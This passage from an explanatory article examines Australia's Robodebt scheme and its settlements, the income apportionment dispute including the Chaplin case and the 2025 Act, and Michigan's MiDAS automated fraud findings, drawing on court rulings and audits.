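Court cases were harder to contain because a judge's ruling on averaging would have applied to everyone. In March 2019 government solicitors advised Human Services that no statute allowed it to assume Masterton had earned her income at an even rate. The department avoided a ruling by recalculating her debt, but it also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which he gave in September 2019. The government conceded Amato's case two months later.

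### The refunds and the 2021 settlement

A group of recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced it would stop raising debts based only on averaged tax data. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly kept. Later that month the government promised to refund every repayment on a debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and cancelled the debts that people hadn't yet paid.

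Justice Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of about $1,970 each. The Royal Commission later gave slightly lower totals of $1.751 billion and $746 million.

The two sides settled the class action on the first day of the trial in November 2020, and Justice Murphy approved the agreement in June 2021. The Commonwealth paid a further $112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Since it was already refunding the debts, the payment was mainly compensation for the time it had held people's money. About 394,000 people were to share it, so the average payment was around $250 after costs. Around 202,000 of the 648,000 class members got nothing.

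Justice Murphy called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He thought ministers and senior officials should have seen that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

### The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption inquiry

That assessment changed when more documents came out. The government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth and heard 115 witnesses. In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had rushed the scheme with little interest in whether it was lawful, and that some had been dishonest to hide its lack of a legal basis. It also found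 that welfare fraud was far smaller than ministers had implied over the years.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate them. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new decision maker, Geoffrey Nettle, reversed the decision not to investigate in February 2025.

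The investigators questioned 39 witnesses in private, including the six people under investigation. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, and that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015. The Commission cleared Morrison, the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, and two other officials of corrupt conduct.

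The finding on Morrison is consistent with the Royal Commission's published criticism of him, because a person can fail to ask an obvious question without intending to deceive anyone. The investigators reached their findings on the balance of probabilities. They didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because witnesses' key admissions to the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence couldn't prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

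### The 2026 settlement and the people it leaves out

The documents also led two class action members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, to apply in September 2024 for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, long after the deadline. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew or recklessly ignored that it would probably harm people. The two sides reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

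The Commonwealth must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. The new amount includes up to $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment scheme and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded the litigation receives $35 million from the compensation money, and any money left over returns to the Commonwealth. About 116,000 people had registered.

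People who repaid money on an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss, unless the department later recalculated the debt and found that they owed at least as much as they had paid. People excluded for that reason, and people who never repaid anything, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Justice Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the others by the end of July 2028.

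No court has ruled on the misfeasance claim. Justice Beach thought it was difficult to prove against individual officials, but stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems were well known.

Some people who received Robodebt letters still get nothing because they replied with their own income details, such as payslips, and the department calculated their debts from those details without averaging. Their lawyers had argued in the earlier proceedings that the unlawful scheme tainted these debts too. Justice Murphy thought this argument would probably fail, because the information was accurate and could support a debt. Justice Beach also accepted the exclusion as fair. Five of the 467 objections lodged by March 2026 were about the exclusion, including one from a person who wrote that this group "have done nothing wrong".

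The exclusion follows from the legal fault the Commonwealth admitted, which was relying on averages, but it can leave people who cooperated worse off than people who did not. Suppose Centrelink had overpaid two people by the same amount. One went through old payslips, answered the letter, and repaid an accurate debt. The other ignored the letter, repaid an averaged debt, and later got the money back with compensation.

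### The unfinished reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Commonwealth consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, and that departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites and release the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the Commonwealth consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias.

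These measures would have exposed the averaging rule sooner, but they wouldn't have been enough to stop it. Recipients already had a right of review, and tribunal members kept finding in their favour. Several less prominent recommendations deal more directly with how the scheme survived. Officials proposing a new policy to Cabinet would have to state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice about this. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on social security, and departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

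On 13 November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 numbered recommendations, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. In deciding to make no recommendations of its own, the National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that by March 2026 the government had implemented those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The government's commitment on automated decisions is much weaker. The Royal Commission asked it only to "consider" legislation, so it could accept the recommendation without promising to pass a law.

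## Income apportionment in Australia: a second disputed estimate and Parliament's answer

People who answered a Robodebt letter with payslips avoided having a year's pay averaged, but Centrelink often still had to estimate when they had earned the money. Until December 2020, wages generally counted in the benefit fortnight in which a person did the work. Many payslips covered dates that didn't match the benefit fortnights, or didn't list the days worked. When officials couldn't tell which fortnight a wage belonged to, they spread it evenly over the payslip's dates and split it between two or more benefit fortnights. This practice, called income apportionment, lasted about three decades. The government now accepts that it was generally unlawful.

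### One payslip, two fortnights

In *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows $1,400 for a 14-day period that starts halfway through one benefit fortnight and ends halfway through the next. The worker earned $1,120 of it in the first benefit fortnight and $280 in the second. Centrelink would divide $1,400 by 14 to get $100 a day, and count $700 in each fortnight.

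The effect on the benefit depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. The table uses the hypothetical benefit described at the start, which pays 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 for every 100 earned above 150. It applies that benefit to the Ombudsman's figures and to two invented wages.

| Two-week wage | Earned in each fortnight | Benefit, counting days worked | Benefit, spreading the wage | Effect of spreading |
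|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,120 and 280 | 115 + 535 = 650 | 325 + 325 = 650 | none |
| 1,800 | 1,800 and 0 | 0 + 600 = 600 | 225 + 225 = 450 | 150 too low |
| 1,000 | 1,000 and 0 | 175 + 600 = 775 | 425 + 425 = 850 | 75 too high |

In the first row, both fortnights get the wrong amount but the errors cancel out. In the second, the worker earned more than enough in one fortnight to lose the whole benefit. Spreading moves some of the surplus into a fortnight where it reduces the benefit, so a reviewer would demand 150 from someone who owed nothing. The third worker gains because spreading uses the second fortnight's income-free allowance of 150.

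The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025*, a briefing for members of parliament, works through a similar case using the real rates for a single unemployed person in March 2020. Counting the days worked gives an entitlement of $526.50 over two fortnights, while spreading the income gives $463.80, so a review would have wrongly found an overpayment of $62.70.

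Officials relied on section 1073B of the Social Security Act. The section was in force from September 2003 to 6 December 2020 and converted the income from one benefit fortnight into a daily rate, so $210 became $15 a day. It allowed officials to spread wages across several fortnights only for people with regular hours and pay. Officials later told a Senate committee that income apportionment went back to at least 1991, and that they hadn't established when or why it began.

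Apportionment involved much less guesswork than Robodebt. It spread a wage over the period covered by a payslip, typically a week to a month, and the payslip showed that the person had earned the money. Anderson also concluded that the agencies, unlike Robodebt's designers, had genuinely misunderstood the law.

### How many debts, and how wrong

A senator questioned the practice in October 2020, and in February 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ordered Centrelink to recalculate two debts. From July 2021 the agencies paused most reviews of affected debts while they took legal advice. The Ombudsman's office was already investigating complaints about delays, but the agencies didn't tell it why the reviews were slow until early 2023.

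In August 2023 the Ombudsman counted about 100,000 actual and potential debts. His second report, *Accountability in Action* (2023), raised the total to about 108,000, made up of 14,879 requests for review, 6,654 requests for an explanation and some 87,000 files that might become debts. Reviews had been waiting 427 days on average, against a target of 49. A telephone script for staff described the problem as a "policy change". Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, also reduced one person's debt without explaining that it had calculated the original amount unlawfully.

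Those cases were only the ones officials had already identified. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that about 5.5 million debts since the early 1990s, held by around 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion, may have been affected.

Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, report what Services Australia found when it sampled old files. About 64 per cent of the debts involving wages relied on apportionment. Recalculating those debts reduced their total value by about 7 per cent. This was a much smaller reduction than under Robodebt, where the whole debt often disappeared, but it is a net figure in which increases and reductions partly cancel out. Officials could recalculate only a minority of the sampled cases, and they compared apportionment with another fallback method, which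 counted wages when people received them, so nobody knows how far the debts were from the amounts people actually owed.

### Matthew Chaplin's missing dates

Most affected cases were on hold, but Matthew Chaplin's reached the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. According to *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), he worked casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014–15 while receiving youth allowance, a benefit for students and young jobseekers. He was supposed to report his pay before tax but reported his take-home pay. Tax office data revealed the difference in 2019, and the department demanded $911.98.

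His benefit fortnights ran from Thursday to Wednesday and his working weeks from Monday to Sunday. His payslips showed his hours but not which days he worked. For the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned $473.55, which belonged to one benefit fortnight if he had worked Monday to Wednesday and to the next if he had worked Thursday to Sunday. His employer had kept no record of the dates.

By the time the tribunal heard the case, the government had conceded that spreading was unlawful. The department proposed instead to count a wage in the fortnight when Chaplin received it if nobody could establish when he had earned it, which reduced the debt to $806.16. Chaplin's lawyers argued that the department couldn't count those wages at all.

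The Act counted income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received", and each tribunal and court that heard the case read those words differently. One tribunal member accepted spreading income as a way of finding the facts but rejected the department's new method. A panel of three then decided that a casual worker earns a week's pay only at the end of the week. In July 2025 the Federal Court unanimously disagreed, holding that people earn their pay on the days they work, but by two votes to one it allowed the department's method.

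Justice Kennett dissented. He thought that the law gave a "single correct answer" about each fortnight's benefit, and that missing documents couldn't change it. In his view, officials should demand money only if they are satisfied that they overpaid that amount, so they can't recover an overpayment they can no longer establish.

On 17 June 2026 the High Court unanimously decided for the department. It read the provision as requiring officials to count any income they knew a person had received. The judges did not accept that Parliament meant to exclude known wages from the income test merely because nobody could date them. Officials therefore had to count the money in the earliest fortnight in which they could be satisfied that the person had earned or received it. On this reading, the date of receipt becomes the legally relevant date, not just a proxy, when no earlier date can be established.

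The court held that officials who issue a debt notice must form their opinion reasonably, from the available information and with a correct understanding of the law. The ruling didn't approve spreading, and it gives no support to Robodebt.

Before the judgment, Rudge and O'Donovan had argued that recipients shouldn't bear the cost of missing records. Chaplin handed over every payslip. The department had the power to ask for his working dates at the time but didn't. Rudge and O'Donovan also pointed out that students can carry unused income allowances forward, so putting a wage in the wrong fortnight may change later payments too.

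Their argument is weaker for Chaplin than for many others, as they partly acknowledge. He had a duty to report what he earned each fortnight and reported the wrong figure. The High Court expected officials to rely on recipients' regular reports, which should help people who reported correctly, but it also said that no one should benefit from giving incorrect information.

### The 2025 Act and the payment scheme

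In November 2025, while Chaplin's appeal to the High Court was pending, Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*. Since 5 December 2025, no past decision about wages earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 is invalid "merely because" officials used apportionment, and the law treats such decisions as always having been valid. People can still challenge a debt for other errors. The Act also preserves claims based on rights that already existed under the general law, which is made by judges rather than by statute.

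The validation expressly excludes Robodebt, but the Parliamentary Library says it is unclear how the exclusion applies to people who sent payslips in reply to a Robodebt letter. Centrelink probably apportioned many of the wages on those payslips. The Robodebt settlements left these people out.

For new calculations about old wages, the Act contains a deeming rule with three steps. Officials use the first one that the information they hold allows:

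1. If they can identify the benefit fortnight in which the person earned the wage, they count it there.
2. If they know only the dates that the pay covers, they spread it evenly over those dates.
3. If they don't know those dates either, they count it in the fortnight when the person received it.

Under this rule, Chaplin's $473.55 would be divided into $67.65 a day, with $202.95 counted in the first fortnight and $270.60 in the second. The method the government had conceded was unlawful now ranks above the one the High Court upheld six months later.

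The Act also set up a payment scheme for debts from 20 September 2003 to 6 December 2020, described on Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* page. People with debts under $200 receive the full amount of the debt. Those with larger debts receive $200 if the debt is below $2,000, $400 if it is below $5,000 and $600 if it is $5,000 or more. People must apply by 29 January 2027, although CSMC (2026), a support organisation for single mothers, says in its fact sheet that those in special circumstances have another year.

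Accepting the money doesn't cancel the debt, and Services Australia may ask people to resume repayments. Those who accept it can't sue over the use of apportionment, but they can still seek a review of the debt. The Act also waived about 1.2 million potential debts of less than $250 that officials had not yet raised.

### Was it fair to change the law afterwards?

The government argues largely that correcting the debts would be disproportionate to the sums involved. In a statement published by the Department of Social Services, *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers put the median affected debt at $330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years. They called the practice a genuine misinterpretation that had spared recipients paperwork. If a typical debt changed by 7 per cent, as in the sample, the correction would be about $23, far less than the cost of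 finding old records and recalculating by hand. The social services minister told Parliament that recalculating millions of debts would take billions of dollars from other services and distress the people affected.

The department also argues in its analysis that apportionment must have been reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is a poor argument, because people could hardly challenge a calculation that nobody had explained to them. Even after 2020, the agencies' letters didn't describe it properly.

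Anglicare Australia, a network of welfare charities, objected that validation denied people proper consideration of their cases. The Australian Council of Social Service wanted the government to waive the paused debts. The Ombudsman had also raised a mass waiver as an option, but warned that it wouldn't help people who had already repaid a debt or been paid too little benefit. A waiver would also have avoided the cost of recalculation, so that cost alone can't justify keeping the debts. The government also needed to show that it was fair to recover money on the old figures. Its best evidence is the sample, which suggests that most people owed something close to what the department had demanded.

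Rudge and O'Donovan call the payments inadequate for most debts. The payments are fairly generous compared with the average error, since $600 is more than 7 per cent of any debt below about $8,570. But the average doesn't show how wrong a particular person's debt was. Someone whose debt was wrong by $1,500 gets the same payment as someone with an equally large debt that was almost right.

The most serious gap concerns criminal convictions. Prosecutors identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts involved apportionment, and two of those convicted over affected debts were in custody in November 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told Parliament that the bill didn't appear to provide a remedy for people convicted over such debts. The payment scheme excludes anyone found guilty of fraud over the debt. Services Australia reasons that apportionment may have changed the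 amount without changing the person's intent. That reasoning is fair on the question of guilt, but the size of a debt can also affect whether prosecutors bring a charge and how heavy the sentence is.

### Default tax assessments

Australian tax officials have long been allowed to estimate a person's taxable income. Under section 167 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, if someone doesn't file a return, or the Commissioner of Taxation isn't satisfied with it, the commissioner may assess the amount that in the commissioner's judgment should be taxed. That amount becomes the person's taxable income. Officials can base this estimate, called a default assessment, on bank deposits, spending or growth in the person's assets. A taxpayer who disputes it in a tribunal or court must prove that it is excessive and what the correct figure should be, so showing that the estimate was crude isn't enough.

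Like a default tax assessment, Robodebt left people to disprove an estimate, but no statute required them to. Default assessments apply to people who have failed in a known duty to file an adequate return, whereas Deanna Amato had reported her income every fortnight. A default assessment also estimates annual income for a tax on annual income, so the periods match.

A default assessment can still be wrong, and a person who has lost their records may have to pay tax on income they never had. Parliament accepted that risk because people could otherwise reduce their tax by not filing, and taxpayers can learn the rule before deciding whether to keep their receipts. The 2025 Act gives apportionment the statutory basis it lacked, but it came too late for anyone to prepare. A student who earned casual wages in 1995 could not have known that, 30 years later, a note of the days worked would decide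 which step of the rule applied.

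## Michigan's MiDAS: averaged wages and automatic findings of fraud

When Michigan's unemployment agency didn't know in which weeks people had earned their wages, it also spread the wages evenly, and it then decided that many of these people had lied. It charged penalties of up to four times the supposed debt, compared with a tenth in Deanna Amato's case. The agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it opened to claimants in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could send a questionnaire, issue a finding of fraud, add a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee considering the evidence.

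### A quarterly total and a weekly claim

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules. Claimants in Michigan had to certify every week that they were still eligible and report any earnings. Their employers reported wages only once a quarter, according to Gerdes's 2016 paper for bankruptcy lawyers, *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

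A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by telling the agency that the person had resigned, or when the software found a discrepancy between someone's benefits and their wages. A dissenting appeals judge described this comparison in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 ruling published on FindLaw. The software searched up to six years of records, divided each person's quarterly wages by 13, and treated the result as their pay in every week of the quarter.

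Suppose a woman earns $780 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, $3,900 in all, and then loses her job. For each of the remaining eight weeks, she truthfully reports that she earned nothing, and she receives benefits. Her employer later reports $3,900 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, so all eight of her claims now look false. If the benefit falls by $1 for every $2 earned, the agency will calculate that it overpaid her $150 a week, or $1,200 in total.

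Both the employer's report and her claims are correct. The employer would have reported the same $3,900 if she had worked five weeks at $780 or 13 weeks at $300, so the total can't show whether she worked in week eight.

The agency made a calculation of this kind in Khadija Cole's case. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it in his December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants. The agency found that Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from April to June 2014. It demanded that she repay her full $362 benefit for each week, $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so she may well have misreported her income. But a wage identical to the cent for 13 weeks suggests that the agency divided a total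 evenly across them, and it isn't evidence of what she earned in any particular week.

The averaging policy came from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company the state had hired. CSG recommended it for cases where the employer hadn't responded and the claimant had given no credible information about earnings. According to the dissenting judge, the software averaged the wages before the agency asked questions.

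### How a missing answer became fraud

When the software found a discrepancy, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence received an email telling them to check their online account, and had 10 days to answer. Others got the form by post and, according to the district court, had 14 days.

The form was titled "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification" and did not contain the word "fraud". Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally provided false information, and then choose a reason why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The agency had written rules, known as logic trees, for turning the reply into a decision, and the software company FAST Enterprises programmed them into MiDAS.

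| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |
| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim or the weekly reports | Fraud |
| Hadn't yet received the wages when reporting | Overpayment by mistake |
| Reported pay after deductions instead of before | Overpayment by mistake |
| Didn't understand how to report, or thought the employer did it | Overpayment by mistake |
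| Other | Left the automatic process |

A claimant who denied lying but ticked "I needed the money" still received a finding of fraud. Almost everyone who claims unemployment benefit needs the money, so that answer is no evidence that they lied. The state's auditors made much the same point in an April 2016 audit, which Gerdes quotes. A claimant could also receive a finding of fraud for truthfully saying that their daughter had filled in the forms.

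Most of the automatic fraud findings involved people who hadn't replied, according to a federal investigation cited in FindLaw's text of the dissent. State auditors examined a sample of 60 findings and found that 46 concerned 22 claimants who had not answered. The agency had charged those 22 people $184,795 in penalties, an average of $8,400 each, and had never told them that it would treat a failure to reply as fraud.

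CSG had recommended making this clear on the form. The agency left the warning out, along with the facts about the allegation that its earlier questionnaires had included. It seems to have been more receptive to CSG's advice to offer fewer innocent explanations on the form and to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". CSG did want an examiner to review the software's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

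To find fraud from averaged wages, the agency had to infer from a quarterly total that a person had worked in a particular week, and from a missing reply or a ticked box that the person had meant to deceive. If 70 per cent of the people flagged had worked in the disputed weeks, and 60 per cent of those had lied about it, each inference would be right more often than not, but only 42 per cent of the people flagged would have committed fraud.

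The inference about intent was the weaker one. MiDAS had no programming to distinguish a lie from a mistake, and not replying is evidence of fraud only if people who have lied are less likely to reply than people who haven't. Some people who had lied probably did ignore the form, but the agency was often writing to people who had stopped claiming months or years earlier. Many of them had moved, no longer checked their accounts, or thought that answering was optional.

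Employees took part in many cases, but they usually made little difference because they applied the same logic trees. The companies that worked on MiDAS argued in court that human examiners had decided most of the five claimants' cases. The files contained the word "batch" wherever the software had moved a case forward by itself. Kristen Mendyk's cases went from pending to closed within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. Judge Lawson thought the degree of automation mattered less than the companies suggested, because the rules required a finding of fraud against anyone who hadn't replied, whether a person or the software applied them.

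### Penalties, letters and appeals

A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of twice that amount if the overpayment was under $500, or four times if it was $500 or more. The agency also charged interest at 1 per cent a month. The woman in the example would owe $6,000 for a $1,200 overpayment, including the penalty. If the finding came four years later, interest compounded daily would bring the total to about $9,700.

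MiDAS sent the decision in three letters. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person, another said the person had intentionally misled the agency, and the last demanded repayment. The first two had the same title and form number, and none explained why the agency believed the person had lied. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could start taking their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

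Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said that she had resigned, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. Cahoo didn't answer the questionnaire in her online account. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits, which was careless but wasn't evidence of why she had left a job two years before.

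Mendyk did not receive the agency's letters because they went to an old address. The post office returned several of them, but the agency kept collecting and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She had agreed to keep her address up to date, and she accepts that she reported the wrong wages but says this was a mistake. State auditors found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on the letters.

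People who did appeal often waited a long time. A state audit of February 2016 found that the backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the television station FOX 17 (2016). Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that reached them, according to *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, an article in the newsletter of the Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation. This low rate probably makes the findings as a whole look less accurate than they were, because people with a good defence have more reason to appeal.

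The appeals also showed that the agency sometimes had evidence that would have cleared people. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, gives several examples. In April 2014 a judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, after an agency representative confirmed that he had correctly reported leaving his job. Nathan Gazza had faxed his form to the agency, which scanned it into a document store that MiDAS couldn't read, so nobody processed his answer.

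Judges began making such rulings more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings. As in Australia, each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. When the newspaper asked whether the agency had lost or corrupted data while moving it from the old computer system, a spokesman said this was "a very technical question" and never answered it.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed the findings in stages, and people often quote the results without saying how many cases they cover. Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016 that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed 22,427 fully automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, which is the source of the well-known figure of 93 per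 cent.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had done some of the work. It published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final totals in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Results published | Type of case | Reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
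|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fully automatic | 22,427 | 20,965 (93 per cent) |
| May 2017, interim | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5 per cent) |
| August 2017, final | Decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 (85 per cent) |
| August 2017, final | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 (44 per cent) |

The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people hadn't appealed, and the agency reversed about 70 per cent of the findings. It had evidently changed how it sorted the cases, since the number it classed as decided by computer had risen to 40,195. If that total includes the 22,427 cases from the first review, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the findings in the rest. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

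Cases with human involvement were therefore wrong less often, but 44 per cent is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The comparison also doesn't show how much the staff helped, because the cases that reached an investigator may have been different to begin with. For example, more of those claimants may have replied.

A reversal didn't mean the person had been entitled to all of the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. In others, it had learned that the wages in an employer's quarterly report were earned in weeks when the person wasn't claiming benefits.

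Averaging caused far more of the errors in the cases involving staff. It accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the May results, about 4,950 cases, or a third of all those reviewed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people may have worked while claiming, but the agency was making the accusation and had no evidence of it, so reversal was the right outcome. In a further 5 per cent of the reversals, there had been no overpayment.

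In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. It owed refunds in only 13 per cent of the cases reversed by May, often because it had never managed to collect the penalty. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

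### The federal objection

The agency turned off automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, later testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The agency was also under pressure from the U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees the states' unemployment programmes and had begun to look into MiDAS.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 opinion by Judge Lawson in the same lawsuit, describes the dispute. On 4 September 2015 a federal official wrote to Moffett-Massey that every finding of fraud required a complete investigation, including a chance for the person to rebut the allegation, and that an automated system could not make the decision. She replied a week later that her staff had spent "countless hours" reading federal manuals and had found nothing that limited automatic adjudication.

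Her reply didn't address the federal requirements that applied even if no manual prohibited the software by name. Federal law required states to offer a fair hearing to people whose claims they denied, and federal rules required public employees to establish the facts and decide eligibility. On 13 November the department reported that Michigan had violated federal law in six ways, including by sending questionnaires and fraud notices that didn't clearly explain the state's suspicions.

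In 2015 the department sent guidance to all states telling them to verify computer matches and leave decisions about fraud to staff. The guidance also required decision letters to contain the main facts, the reason for the decision and the conclusion under state law, according to Gerdes's conference papers. The department separately disallowed the use of averaged quarterly wages to establish that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

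Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had earlier advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. He nevertheless drafted the response in which the agency defended automatic adjudication to the department. Michigan's legislature later prohibited findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

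### What the lawsuits decided

Claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, which requires the state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, was against agency officials. In 2016 Judge Robert Cleland dismissed only one of several claims, according to the Detroit Metro Times. The two sides settled the next year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency agreed to suspend collection, review the old findings, use wages against a claimant only if it could attribute them to a particular week, and send notices by post as well as email.

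A second case, *Bauserman*, sought compensation from the state. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, but only for people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). That left out many of the people MiDAS had affected earliest. The state then argued that the constitution gave claimants no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court ruled four to three that people could recover damages for violations of their constitutional rights if no other law gave them an adequate remedy. The state settled for $20 million that autumn, so no court decided how much compensation a false finding of fraud warranted.

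Cahoo, Cole, Mendyk and two others sued individual officials and the contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that any reasonable official would have known it was unconstitutional to take people's benefits and money in the way the plaintiffs alleged. Judge Lawson later refused to let the five sue on behalf of everyone affected, because whether each person had received proper notice depended on the facts of their case. In 2021 he ruled that the forms hadn't adequately informed people that the agency suspected fraud.

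The Sixth Circuit returned to the case in June 2023 and, in the ruling on FindLaw, decided in favour of Moffett-Massey and Geskey. It relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Evidence showed that the agency hadn't cut off benefits that any of the four remaining claimants were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices with a right of appeal and had taken their money only months or years later. No earlier case clearly prohibited that, so the judges didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. They did write that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that depend on intent, and they criticised the averaging and the penalties.

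The dissenting judge thought people lost their rights as soon as the agency issued the finding, because the finding created the debt and disqualified them from benefits. On this view, the questionnaire was their only chance to defend themselves beforehand. The majority's view is reasonable for someone who received the letters and let the deadline pass. It is much less convincing for Mendyk, but neither side had produced evidence that the two officials were responsible for how the agency handled returned mail.

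The contractors argued that they had only done what the agency asked, but Judge Lawson refused to end the case early on that basis. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS, and CSG had managed the project as well as advising on it, so a jury could find that each had contributed to the harm. He didn't find either company liable, and the claims against them were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled.

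Bankruptcy cancels many debts but not those arising from fraud, and the agency asked bankruptcy judges to accept its fraud findings as final. In *Green* (2016), Judge James Boyd refused, because the agency had held no hearing and had not identified the examiner. He held a trial instead. The evidence showed that Barrid Green had been working part-time for the city of Grand Rapids while certifying that he had no work. After hearing Green's explanation, Judge Boyd found that the agency had proved intent to defraud, so bankruptcy did not cancel the $7,984 in benefits and $31,416 in penalties that Green owed.

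### Pandemic fraud and the replacement for MiDAS

The agency faced far more fraud a few years later. Michigan paid about $40 billion in unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. In 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that about $2.8 billion had probably gone to people claiming under someone else's name, and $5.7 billion to claims that probably involved intentional misrepresentation. Like the British department's fraud statistics, these are estimates of total losses, not findings about particular claimants.

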